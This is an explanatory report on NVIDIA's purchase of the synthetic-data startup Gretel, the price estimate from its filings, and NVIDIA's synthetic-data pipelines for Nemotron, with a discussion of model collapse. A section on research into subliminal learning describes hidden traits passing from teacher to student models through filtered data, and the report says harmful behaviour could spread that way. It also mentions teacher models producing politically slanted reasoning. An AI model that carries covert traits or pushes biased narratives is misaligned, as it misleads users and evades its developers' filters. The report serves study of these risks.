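# NVIDIA's 2025 acquisition of Gretel and its synthetic data strategy

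## What did NVIDIA buy, and what is known about the price?

In March 2025 NVIDIA, the American company whose chips train most large AI models, bought Gretel, a startup of about 80 people. Gretel sold software for making synthetic data, which is produced by a computer program or an AI model rather than written by people or recorded from the world. NVIDIA has not published the price. The reported figure, more than $320 million, comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Wired for *Nvidia Bets Big on Synthetic Data* (March 2025). The best check on it is NVIDIA's accounts for the quarter.

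Synthetic data takes three main forms: tables, text and simulated scenes. A program can generate tables, such as rows of invented patients whose ages and diagnoses follow the same patterns as a real hospital's records. A language model can write questions and answers, documents or computer code. A simulator can draw scenes, such as a street or a warehouse, and label every object correctly, because it placed the objects itself. NVIDIA already had tools for scenes (Omniverse Replicator, from 2022) and for text (the Nemotron-4 340B models, from June 2024). Gretel had started with tables of personal records.

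Developers want synthetic data because real data is scarce, private or expensive. Ana-Maria Cretu, who studies the privacy of synthetic data at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, gave Wired the example of a hospital that has records from only 1,000 patients with a certain cancer. Synthetic records could enlarge the dataset, correct an imbalance in it, and be shared with a partner when the hospital cannot share the real ones. However, a generator that learns only from those 1,000 patients cannot add facts about the cancer that their records lack.

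Language model developers worry mostly about getting enough data. Websites increasingly restrict the use of their text, and Cretu said that "synthetic data" has become a catch-all for any way of getting more of it. Generated data also needs less manual work, which matters to small developers. But Alex Bestall, whose company Rightsify licenses music to AI developers, told Wired that contracts often require human data, giving the example of a mix of 60 percent human and 40 percent synthetic. Models may also get worse when they train on other models' output, which researchers call model collapse.

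The amount of data a developer needs depends on the stage of training. Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a task or behaviour, such as answering questions about insurance claims. It costs far less, so a company that could never afford to pre-train a model can still fine-tune one that somebody else supplies. This is often an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) other people can download and run under a licence. Gretel built its later business on models of this kind.

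### Gretel before the sale

Wired names three founders, Alex Watson, John Myers and Ali Golshan, who started the company in 2019. The venture firm Greylock, which invested from the first round, lists a fourth on its portfolio page, Greylock's *Gretel*. He is Laszlo Bock, a former head of human resources at Google. Golshan's comments in a 2022 interview, Greylock's *Making Data Work*, mostly explain the difference. He mentioned "my two co-founders" when describing who ran the company, and later described Bock as a co-founder who sat on the board. Watson was the first chief executive. By October 2021 Golshan had taken over that job, and Watson went on to run product and applied research.

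At first Gretel was a privacy company. Many firms held data that their own engineers could not access, and mostly only large technology companies could afford specialists to anonymise it. Ramaswamy (2020), in *The GitHub of Data*, explained that Greylock invested because Gretel would make sensitive datasets easy to share, as GitHub had done for code. The product had three parts, which customers could use separately or in sequence. The first found and labelled sensitive fields, the second encrypted or replaced them, and the third trained a model on the customer's records to generate new ones.

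In 2022, Golshan described several ways customers used Gretel. Illumina, the genomics company, worked with Gretel on artificial genetic datasets with hundreds of thousands of columns. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to better detect heart disease in women but had about ten times as many records from men, so Gretel generated more female records. Some customers had no data and wanted Gretel to fill in a table based on their description of its columns, which Golshan called the "data from nothing" problem. This use was closest to what NVIDIA already offered with Nemotron, where developers ask a model for training examples that nobody has collected.

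Golshan also said that synthetic data often gives better results than raw data, because raw data may have missing fields and bad labels, while a synthetic dataset has already been labelled and cleaned. But a customer who cleaned the original records might see much of the same gain.

By the time of the sale, Gretel was selling developers fine-tuned versions of existing open models rather than building large models of its own, according to Wired. The fine-tuning added safety features and differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a program outputs). Gretel also sold through the big cloud companies. In November 2023 it announced an agreement with Amazon Web Services under which selected businesses got help from both companies' experts. CRN's *Nvidia Buys Synthetic Data Startup Gretel To Boost AI, LLMs* (2025) lists a partnership with Microsoft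 Azure from about the same time, and one with Google Cloud from October 2024 that brought Gretel's generator into BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

CRN also repeats the company's claim that more than 150,000 developers used Gretel, but that figure does not show how many of them paid. Golshan said in 2022 that most users begin with the free open-source code, move to the free tier and "graduate from there".

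Gretel had raised most of its money by October 2021, when it announced a $50 million round led by Anthos Capital and put its total at $65.5 million over three rounds. Wired, citing PitchBook, gives a total of more than $67 million at the time of the sale, so Gretel seems to have raised very little after 2021. The $320 million valuation therefore probably dates from the 2021 round, a year before ChatGPT came out. Hiring was slower than Golshan had hoped. Gretel had 40 employees in early 2022, and he wanted to double that within the year and again the next, but it had about 80 at the time of the sale.

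### What Wired reported and what NVIDIA has confirmed

Wired published its story on 19 March 2025, during NVIDIA's annual developer conference. Two people "with direct knowledge of the deal" told Wired the price was nine figures and exceeded Gretel's $320 million valuation, which puts it between $320 million and $1 billion. The exact terms remained unknown. Spokespeople for both companies declined to comment.

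Other outlets reported the story at once, but none found a second source for the price. MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2025) reported that NVIDIA again declined to comment. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly acquires Gretel for $320M+ to strengthen AI training tools* (2025) discussed the strategy "presuming the acquisition report is correct". CRN, citing Wired, wrote that NVIDIA had completed the purchase on 19 March, but Wired's article was published that day and gave no completion date.

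NVIDIA has since confirmed the purchase. According to Alex Watson's staff profile on NVIDIA's developer site, Watson joined the company in 2025 "with the acquisition of Gretel". The profile includes no financial details, so the reported price still depends on Wired's two sources.

Some deal databases give an exact price. Signalbase's *NVIDIA Acquires Gretel for $320 Million to Enhance AI Technology Integration* (2025) lists the deal value as $320,000,000, but that is Gretel's earlier valuation. If Wired's sources are right, NVIDIA paid more.

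### The price against NVIDIA's accounts

NVIDIA bought Gretel in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, so the cost should appear somewhere in NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Neither this filing nor the results release that NVIDIA (2025) issued on the same day mentions Gretel by name. This is not very surprising, because NVIDIA had $44.1 billion of revenue in the quarter and spent less than one day's worth of it in cash on acquisitions. But the filing does give totals for all the quarter's acquisitions, which put some limits on what Gretel can have cost.

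| Item in the filing | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions, net of cash acquired | $383 million | Cash paid for all acquisitions, minus the cash that the purchased companies held |
| Increase in goodwill | $310 million | The part of the purchase prices above the value of the assets NVIDIA could identify |
| Increase in acquisition-related intangible assets | $108 million | Assets such as technology that came with purchased companies, before amortisation |
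| Equity awards assumed | $22 million | The purchase-price share of staff awards that NVIDIA took over from the purchased companies |
| Shares for key employees of a company bought on 14 March | $44.3 million | NVIDIA stock, in instalments up to fiscal year 2030 |
| Shares for key employees of a company bought on 24 March | $83.3 million | NVIDIA stock, already issued |

The first four rows allow a rough cross-check. NVIDIA gave $405 million in cash and assumed awards. In return it recorded mostly goodwill and intangible assets, which total $418 million. Tax liabilities or payments still owed, for example, could easily explain the $13 million difference. So the purchase price, in the accounting sense, of everything NVIDIA bought that quarter was a little over $400 million, and Gretel's part cannot have been larger than that.

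A headline price can be larger, however, because accountants normally treat money or shares promised to staff on condition that they stay as pay for future work, not as part of the purchase price. People who describe a deal to a reporter may well include them. The shares for key employees in the last two rows are probably of this kind, since the statement of shareholders' equity has no separate line for stock issued to buy companies. Ordinary retention grants for 80 new employees would be too small to detect in NVIDIA's total for the quarter, which was 44 million stock units worth about $4.7 billion at the average grant price. Any cash Gretel held would also make the headline price higher, because the $383 million is net of it.

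Other purchases lower the estimate, and one of them may have been large. On 26 March The Information reported that NVIDIA was in advanced talks to buy Lepton AI, a startup that rented out servers with NVIDIA chips, for several hundred million dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia close to acquiring AI cloud provider Lepton AI in nine-figure deal* (2025). The purchase was complete by 9 April, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA acquires Chinese GPU cloud startup Lepton AI* (2025), which also cites The Information. If so, the Lepton and Gretel purchases fell in the same quarter.

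The reported prices, more than $320 million for Gretel and several hundred million dollars for Lepton, total well over the $405 million in cash that NVIDIA reported for all its acquisitions. Either one of the reports is too high, or NVIDIA paid part of the money later or as staff pay. Staff pay seems the most likely explanation, at least for Lepton. It had about 20 employees and had raised only an $11 million seed round, so a price of several hundred million dollars would mostly have been for keeping its people, including two well-known founders.

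The filing gives dates for two purchases, 14 March and 24 March, but does not name the companies, so it is unclear which one was Gretel. Wired wrote on 19 March that NVIDIA "has acquired" Gretel, which fits the earlier date better, but its sources may have been describing a signed deal that closed on 24 March. Lepton appears to be neither purchase, since its talks were still going on 26 March. If so, NVIDIA bought at least three companies in the quarter, and the $383 million covers Gretel and at least two others.

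The available evidence supports only an estimate of the price. If Gretel was the company bought on 14 March, adding its $44.3 million in staff shares to the $405 million gives a maximum of about $450 million. With the 24 March shares, the maximum is closer to $490 million. Both maximums assume that the sellers of every other company received no cash in the quarter, and any cash paid to Lepton's owners would lower them by the same amount. A price between $320 million and $400 million, including some stock for employees, is consistent with Wired's sources and the accounts. A price of $500 million or more would require large retention grants or deferred payments that nobody has reported.

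On that estimate, Gretel sold for at most about a quarter more than its probable 2021 valuation, after three years of heavy investment in AI. The deal was also small for NVIDIA, which had paid $700 million for the software company Run:ai a year earlier. In December 2025, NVIDIA agreed to spend $20 billion on technology and key staff from the chip company Groq, according to Fortune's *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* (2026).

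## How did NVIDIA generate training text with Nemotron-4 340B, and does the method hold up?

In June 2024, nine months before the Gretel purchase, NVIDIA released three open-weight language models called Nemotron-4 340B and published the method it used to make their fine-tuning data. The date comes from a timeline in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. The base model had little training beyond pre-training, the instruct model could also follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the reward model scored other models' responses. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but NVIDIA still uses the same basic recipe, in which one model writes examples and another model or a program filters out the bad ones.

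According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), over 98 percent of the data for fine-tuning the instruct model was synthetic. People annotated only about 20,000 examples. Half were for ordinary fine-tuning, and the other half, a dataset called HelpSteer2, recorded people's judgements of responses.

The 98 percent excludes pre-training, the earlier stage in which the base model was trained on 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, news, scientific papers, books and source code. So most of the model's knowledge came from ordinary text, and the synthetic data mainly trained it to use that knowledge in conversation.

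### How the pipeline worked

NVIDIA began with prompts, the questions and requests that a user might type. It had Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, list broad topics and then subtopics. Together with some that staff collected by hand, these came to 3,000 topics. Mixtral then wrote questions and writing tasks about each one. The first versions were usually very short, so NVIDIA had Mixtral rewrite them with more detail. For maths and Python programming, NVIDIA used about 29,000 keywords instead of topics. Some prompts also included a rule that a program can check, such as a requirement that the answer have three paragraphs.

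NVIDIA mixed its synthetic prompts with real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Mixtral's responses to the synthetic prompts got higher helpfulness scores on average than its responses to the real ones, which NVIDIA took as a sign that the synthetic prompts were simpler. A pipeline that starts only from a topic list would probably give a model too little practice on difficult requests.

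Next, a model turned the prompts into three-turn dialogues by playing both the user and the assistant. For the user's turns, NVIDIA gave it the conversation so far and a personality to imitate. To make the questions look more realistic, NVIDIA then deleted polite phrases such as thanks. The reward model scored each dialogue, and NVIDIA dropped those below a threshold.

To build the reward model, NVIDIA replaced the base model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that scores a response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The overall score is a weighted sum of these five. NVIDIA found that separate scores made it easier to tell a helpful response from one that was merely long. NVIDIA trained the reward model on HelpSteer2, so people's judgements on only 10,000 examples shaped which dialogues the company kept.

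The pipeline also produced preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Several intermediate versions of the model answered each prompt. If a prompt had a known solution or a rule that a program could check, NVIDIA ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. Most prompts had neither, so NVIDIA first asked a language model to compare two responses, then asked again with the order swapped, and kept the pair only if the model chose the same response both times.

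NVIDIA later switched from the language model to the reward model as its judge because of their results on RewardBench, a public test of how well judges pick the better of two responses. On the hardest chat pairs, the reward model was right 87 percent of the time. The language model was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Other language models did better, with three versions of GPT-4 scoring between 70 and 75 percent on the same pairs.

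### Why the first teacher did not limit the student

NVIDIA ran the pipeline several times while it was still pre-training the 340B base model. In the first round, Mixtral generated the data, and NVIDIA used it to fine-tune an unfinished version of the base model. The resulting model was better than Mixtral, so NVIDIA used it in the next round to generate data for fine-tuning a later version of the base model.

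The student model could beat its teacher, Mixtral, mainly because even the student's unfinished base model outperformed the base model under Mixtral. Mixtral's examples only had to show the student what a good answer looks like, and the student could supply better content from its own pre-training. Filtering probably helped too, since the student was trained only on Mixtral's better answers.

NVIDIA described this as a "self-reinforcing flywheel effect". However, the base model and the data improved at the same time, and the report gives no scores that separate their effects. Some of the gain between rounds probably came from further pre-training on ordinary text.

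### How the model learned from ranked pairs

NVIDIA fine-tuned the final model first on about 800,000 coding examples, then on 200,000 examples of general tasks. It then trained the model on 160,000 preference examples using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method, and on 300,000 using its own variant, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which it ran three times.

Both methods compare the model in training with a frozen earlier copy. They measure how far the model has moved towards the better response and away from the worse one:

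gap = β · log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − β · log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))

Here p is the probability the model gives a response, p₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives it, and β is a constant. The gap starts at zero. With β set to 1, a gap of 0.5 means the better response has become 1.65 times as likely relative to the worse one, and a gap of 2 means 7.4 times.

In DPO, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) falls whenever the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. This works when the worse response is bad, but often it is only slightly worse, and the model then unlearns a good answer. NVIDIA also saw the probabilities of both responses fall during DPO, even when the better response was very good. It tried to limit these problems by adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the better responses.

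RPO instead gives the gap a target, which is the difference between the two responses' reward scores. The loss for a gap a and a target b is:

loss = σ(b) · log(σ(b) / σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) · log((1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward scores differ by 0.5. If the gap is also 0.5, both logarithms are zero and so is the loss. If the gap has overshot to 2, then σ(b) is 0.62, σ(a) is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.22, so training pushes the gap back down. Plain DPO's loss would fall from 0.47 to 0.13 over the same change, and training would keep widening the gap.

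### What the scores leave open

NVIDIA tested the model after every stage. MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10, and the other scores are percentages. MMLU uses exam questions, GSM8K uses school maths problems, HumanEval uses Python tasks, and IFEval uses requests with rules that can be checked.

| Test | Code | General | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
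| MMLU | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The first round of RPO improved every score, and the later rounds had mixed effects. The largest gain by far was on IFEval, but NVIDIA seems to have taken the rules in its training prompts from IFEval's templates, so the model had trained on the same kinds of rule. RPO also started from the DPO model and used almost twice as many examples, so the table cannot show that RPO beats further DPO on the same data.

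A bigger gap in the evidence is that no run in the report's main text trains the same base model on equal amounts of human and synthetic data. The results do show that a mostly synthetic dataset was enough for a competitive model in 2024. On 136 prompts, human annotators preferred the model to a November 2023 version of GPT-4 in 28 percent of comparisons, preferred GPT-4 in 25 percent, and called the rest ties. It is unknown whether a million human-written examples would have produced a better model, and they would have cost far more.

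### The model collapse objection

A month after the release, Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) in Nature. They trained a model on real data, trained the next model on text or other data the first had generated, and repeated this for several generations. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), which surveys this research, says they tested OPT, a language model from Meta, and two simpler types of generative model. Errors built up from one generation to the next, and rare events disappeared from the output.

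Part of the cause is random sampling. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a rare disease. Even a perfect model that generates 10,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of never mentioning it. If it doesn't, the next model trained on those sentences learns nothing about the disease and can't mention it either.

According to Wired's story on the Gretel sale, one of the company's co-founders replied that repeated training on purely synthetic data is an extreme case that does not reflect how developers work. The co-founder had an obvious interest in this view, but the Nature paper partly supports it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 percent of the original text in each generation's training data, the language model got only slightly worse.

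Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it, a result that *Technohybridism* (2026) also cites. Their mathematical argument uses linear regression. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after n generations is n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulates, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total and adds 1/n² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65, so the total error stays below 1.65 times the first generation's. Language models are much more complicated, but the researchers saw the same pattern when they trained small ones.

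More recent work has mostly narrowed the disagreement to how much real data is enough. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training, according to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026). But the August 2026 survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still treats collapse as a threat to reliability and cites a proof that a model stays stable only if the share of real data is high enough.

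NVIDIA's method in 2024 was far from the conditions that cause collapse. Each round started from a base model trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, many prompts came from real users, and the reward model filtered out poor output. However, *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* describes a 2024 result that choosing data with a reward model turns repeated training into a form of preference optimization. The models should then drift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, which could make their answers better on average but less varied. None of the tests in NVIDIA's table measures variety, so they could have missed such a loss.

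### Traits that filters cannot see

A reward model can only remove problems that show up in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Harmful behaviour could spread in the same way.

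The effect largely vanished when teacher and student had different base models. The numbers apparently carry traces of the teacher's parameters, which affect a student only if it started from nearly the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues also proved a version of this for a single small training step.

Cloud and colleagues did not test Nemotron, so applying their findings to NVIDIA is inference. Mixtral and the 340B model had different base models, so hidden traits probably did not pass between them in the first round. In later rounds, teacher and student came from the same pre-training run, so a quirk in one round's model could plausibly have reached the next despite the filter. The student had trained for longer, which may weaken the effect.

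Some of NVIDIA's newer teacher models occasionally produced reasoning that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, according to NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for Nemotron 3 Nano, a model from December 2025. NVIDIA removes such examples with keyword filters, which will miss bias expressed in words that aren't on the list. Most of these teachers come from other companies and have different base models, so subliminal transfer is less of a concern than openly biased text.

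### Synthetic data in Nemotron 3 and 3.5

For its current generation of models, NVIDIA uses a lot of synthetic data in pre-training too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 2.5 trillion new tokens of English web text, including some that was rephrased or translated by models, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds synthetic sets on programming concepts, formal logic and economics. NVIDIA may be doing this partly because good text is scarce. Nano was trained on about 25 trillion tokens from datasets that total only 10.6 trillion, so much of the material must have been repeated.

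The exact share of synthetic data is hard to work out because *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) counts real and synthetic web pages together. Web text makes up about 49 percent of the first phase of pre-training and 38 percent of the second.

The dataset sizes that NVIDIA (2026) published with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model from August 2026, give a rough minimum for the synthetic share of its pre-training data. The main pre-training collections hold about 12 trillion tokens. At least 1.5 trillion of these, or 12 percent, appear to be specialised synthetic sets, rephrased web pages and machine translations. Including web pages on maths and code that a model had cleaned up would raise the figure to 17 percent. The true share is probably higher, because NVIDIA does not disclose the size of many synthetic datasets.

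NVIDIA now also tests what individual synthetic datasets add. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that legal datasets, most of them synthetic, raised a smaller model's average score on LegalBench from 64.6 to 74.7. Synthetic questions and answers raised another model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. These gains are large, but NVIDIA had generated the questions from the training portions of many public benchmarks, so some of the GPQA gain may come from familiarity with the format. In these tests, NVIDIA also did not compare the synthetic questions with the same number of new human-written ones.

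Fine-tuning still relies mostly on synthetic data, but the teacher models have changed. In 2024 NVIDIA replaced Mixtral with its own models after one round. For the reasoning examples in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it used three Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With DeepSeek as the main teacher for the earlier Ultra model, performance levelled off after one pass through the data, while with Kimi it kept improving over several. NVIDIA's own larger models also serve as teachers. Each 3.5 model trained for 1 trillion tokens to match a larger Nemotron 3 model's probabilities for the next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

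The largest synthetic dataset in this generation contains 2.83 trillion tokens of translations into 22 Indian languages. NVIDIA made most of them with a tool based on Gretel's product. Google's Gemma model did most of the translating and graded the results, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the model may have favoured its own translations. NVIDIA trained Super on only a small part of this dataset. In a run of 100 billion tokens, 10 billion were a mix of synthetic and natural text in Indian languages, and 90 billion came from the earlier training mixture. Scores on five tests in Indian languages rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, but NVIDIA did not measure how much of the gain came from the synthetic text.

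For software engineering, NVIDIA went back to mostly natural data. Before fine-tuning, Super trained on 65 billion tokens. Most came from real code repositories and GitHub issues with their fixes, and only 10 percent were records of AI agents at work. One reason NVIDIA gives is that very long fine-tuning, which uses mostly synthetic data, can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning, where it improves by trial and error.

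## What became of Gretel's team and technology inside NVIDIA?

Gretel's main product became Data Designer, an open-source library that NVIDIA uses to generate training data for its Nemotron models. NVIDIA reports large gains on several skills from data made with the library. Gretel's older business, making private copies of sensitive records, seems to continue in NeMo Safe Synthesizer, a separate tool in NVIDIA's NeMo collection of software for building AI models. Safe Synthesizer is harder to judge because its strongest privacy protection is off by default.

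### From Gretel's platform to an open-source library

Gretel's data-generation platform was called Navigator at the time of the sale. In a post that Plushcap's *April 2025 Summaries* (2025) dates to April, the founders, Golshan, Watson and Myers, announced that Gretel had joined NVIDIA. They promised to combine Gretel's data generation with NVIDIA's computing power and tools for customising models.

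NVIDIA first offered Data Designer as a service that other programs could call. NVIDIA's *Structured Outputs* covers version 25.8.0, whose number suggests August 2025. Developers could also try a hosted version for free, according to *NeMo Data Designer*. In late 2025 NVIDIA released the library under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Watson has said that Data Designer is Gretel's core product and that NVIDIA uses it heavily for Nemotron's training data. Slides from a June 2026 talk at CCAPP, an astrophysics centre at Ohio State University, support this with a total of more than 2.5 trillion tokens processed, which probably includes the prompts that models read as well as the text they wrote.

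On 18 February 2026, Gretel archived the software that customers used to connect to its service, so it no longer gets updates. There seems to be no public account of when the service closed or where its paying customers went.

Watson and Golshan are still listed as NVIDIA staff, but synthetic data is only part of their work. Watson is a senior director of product who helps lead work on synthetic data and on OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents more safely, according to his NVIDIA staff profile. Golshan is a senior director of AI software and also leads product work on OpenShell, according to NVIDIA's *Ali Golshan*. The move towards security fits their backgrounds, since both men began their careers in US intelligence.

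### How Data Designer builds a dataset

The simplest way to generate a dataset is to put every requirement into one long prompt and send it to a strong model thousands of times. Thadaka argues in *Designing Data Designer* that this works badly at scale. A model that has to invent content, keep it varied, follow a format and check its own work usually does at least one of these poorly, often keeping the content varied.

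Data Designer instead treats the dataset as a table. The developer chooses how to fill each column, and NVIDIA's *Columns* describes the main options:

- **Samplers** draw values at random, such as a category from a list or an age from a bell curve. One draw can depend on another, so income can follow occupation.
- **Seed data** comes from existing records or documents, such as a shop's real product names.
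- **Language models** write text or code from a prompt, which can include values from other columns in the same row.
- **Validators** check the result with a program. For Python and for SQL, the language of database queries, Data Designer uses a linter. A linter finds errors such as a missing bracket but can miss code that gives the wrong answer.
- **Judges** are language models that score a row against the developer's criteria, for example from 1 to 5 for accuracy.

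Data Designer sets the order of generation automatically. If the prompt for a review mentions the product name, it generates the name first. It runs columns that don't depend on each other in parallel. The developer usually previews a few rows and corrects the prompts and samplers before starting the full run.

NVIDIA's *Import Data Designer*, a tutorial that builds a table of product reviews, shows why the preview matters. Samplers choose the product category and subcategory, the target age range, the customer, the star rating and the style. A small Nemotron model then generates a product name and writes the review. In one preview row, a 60-year-old reviews an office chair meant for people aged 18 to 25, because the tutorial draws the customer's age and the target age range separately. The review begins "I'm 60, live in East Timothy, VA", repeating details from the model's prompt. The star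 ratings are also skewed because the tutorial draws a number evenly between 1 and 5 and rounds it, which makes one-star and five-star reviews each half as common as two-, three- or four-star reviews.

This tutorial needs two model calls per row, one for the name and one for the review, so its final run of 10 rows took 20 calls. If a developer took the product names from seed data instead and added a judge, which the tutorial lacks, each row would still need two calls, one to write the review and one to score it. If 70 percent of the reviews passed, 1,000 usable rows would need about 1,430 attempts (1,000 ÷ 0.7), or 2,860 calls. A pass rate of 35 percent would double that, so improving the prompts first can greatly reduce the number of calls.

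### Teaching Nemotron to follow a format

NVIDIA has published development notes on several datasets it made for Nemotron. One of these, *Structured Outputs for Nemotron*, deals with formats such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. A developer gives the model a schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and the type of each. A single misplaced bracket can crash the program that reads the answer, and NVIDIA's starting model failed up to 35 percent of the time on standard tests.

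The pipeline began with more than 200 topics, and samplers set each schema's complexity. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, wrote a new schema for every record so the student model could not memorise a few fixed ones. Qwen then wrote a document containing the facts needed to fill in the schema, and made three attempts at the answer. A program checked each attempt and kept the best valid one. Making three attempts instead of one raised the share of records with a valid answer from about 80 percent to over 95 percent. If failures were random, three attempts would have reached 99 percent, so some schemas were probably too hard for Qwen.

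NVIDIA published 9,949 of these records. Training Nemotron 3 Nano on the data raised its score on JSONSchemaBench from 80.2 to 86.9 percent (86.5 in the CCAPP slides), cutting its errors by about a third. On StructEval-Text, which covers five formats, the score rose from 64.5 to 72.1 percent. The pipeline did not produce TOML, a format for settings files, but the model's accuracy on it still rose from 19.2 to 28.4 percent.

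NVIDIA also found that models used as judges could not reliably detect answers that broke the schema, so the pipeline needed a program to catch them. This suggests that synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer exactly.

### Teaching Nemotron to search the web

Web search is harder to check. For *Search Agent SFT Data*, NVIDIA wanted records of a model searching, reading the results and searching again until it found an answer. A person needs 15 to 30 minutes to write one.

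NVIDIA began with Wikidata, a public database of facts, and followed random chains of four to eight links. One chain runs from NVIDIA to its chief executive Jensen Huang, then to Oregon State University, Benton County, and the senator the county is named after. In Data Designer, one model column turned each chain into a question, and another rewrote the question to hide the intermediate steps. MiniMax-M2, another Chinese open-weight model, then tried to answer each question, using about 12 live web searches per question.

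From 50,000 chains, NVIDIA got 37,000 valid ones, 24,000 valid questions and about 7,000 search records. Nemotron 3 Super's score on BrowseComp, a test with 1,266 hard search problems, rose from 0 to 31.28 percent. The gain can't be attributed to the dataset alone, because NVIDIA also used other data in later reinforcement learning.

Many answers in the search records are doubtful. In a sample of 657 unfiltered records, only 181 answers (27.5 percent) matched Wikidata. Sometimes the model was right and Wikidata was out of date, as with the new Japanese owner of U.S. Steel. NVIDIA says later filtering made the final dataset much better. But 6,974 searches ended with an answer and the final dataset also has about 7,000 records, so the filter apparently removed few wrong answers. Super may still have learned how to search from the records, since it had never trained on examples of searching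 before.

The table puts these results beside two others from the CCAPP slides. NVIDIA's *Dev Notes* gives the same scores for database queries.

| Skill | Synthetic records | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a schema | 9,949 published | JSONSchemaBench | 80.2% | 86.9% |
| Searching the web | about 7,000 | BrowseComp | 0% | 31.3% |
| Writing database queries | 96,500 | BIRD | 26.8% | 41.8% |
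| Using tools over several turns | 2 million | Multi-turn accuracy | 2.5% | 27% |

All four are before-and-after results that NVIDIA chose to publish, for skills it chose to train. They are good evidence that targeted synthetic data can fix a specific weakness, but again there is no comparison with human-written data.

### Personas

NVIDIA also uses Data Designer to make Nemotron-Personas, descriptions of invented people that other pipelines use as seed data. A model asked for 10,000 customer questions with no further guidance tends to write questions that sound like they came from the same few customers. Meyer and Corneil write in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* that giving the model a different persona each time produces more variety.

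The method for generating a synthetic person has four steps. A sampler first draws scores for five personality traits. A statistical model built from sources such as census tables then draws age, education, occupation, location and other facts together, to avoid implausible combinations such as a married three-year-old. Next, a language model writes the person's background, skills and hobbies. Finally, a model uses these details to write short descriptions of the person as, for example, a patient, a traveller or a worker.

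The collection has about 53 million personas covering seven countries, but far fewer invented people. The original Japanese dataset has 6 million personas based on 1 million records, because it describes each person several times. If the other datasets have the same ratio, the collection describes about 9 million people.

NVIDIA has used the personas in Nemotron's training to simulate users in practice conversations, vary logic puzzles and write requests that the model should refuse. Meyer and Corneil report no comparison of Nemotron with and without the personas, so the personas' effect on the model is unknown. Census figures determine only the proportions of each group. The language model generates the details, such as what a retired electrician in Pittsburgh is like, and may produce stereotypes despite instructions not to.

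In November 2026 NVIDIA released two more Japanese datasets, according to FinWave Japan's *NVIDIA、日本語AI向け合成データセット2種を公開、金融領域のペルソナ900万件に* (2026). One of them, Nemotron Personas Finance Japan, has 9 million personas from 1 million records and adds details such as income, assets and saving habits. The startup Elith built it. Companies including Mizuho, Tokio Marine and the Bank of Fukuoka gave advice and reviewed drafts but supplied no customer data.

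Nemotron PII Japan has about 100,000 invented documents of 43 types, such as medical certificates and loan papers. Labels mark all the names, addresses and other personal information. Developers can use it to train a model that hides these details before a document reaches a chatbot. NVIDIA used Data Designer for an earlier dataset of the same kind, Nemotron PII.

### What differential privacy promises

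Personas built from published statistics carry little privacy risk, because no individual's record goes into them. The risk is much greater in making a synthetic copy of a hospital's patient table, because a generator trained on real records can memorise some of them. Gretel's original business was making such copies.

Differential privacy limits how much it can reveal about any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's record is in only one of them. A program M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

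Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. The other term, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

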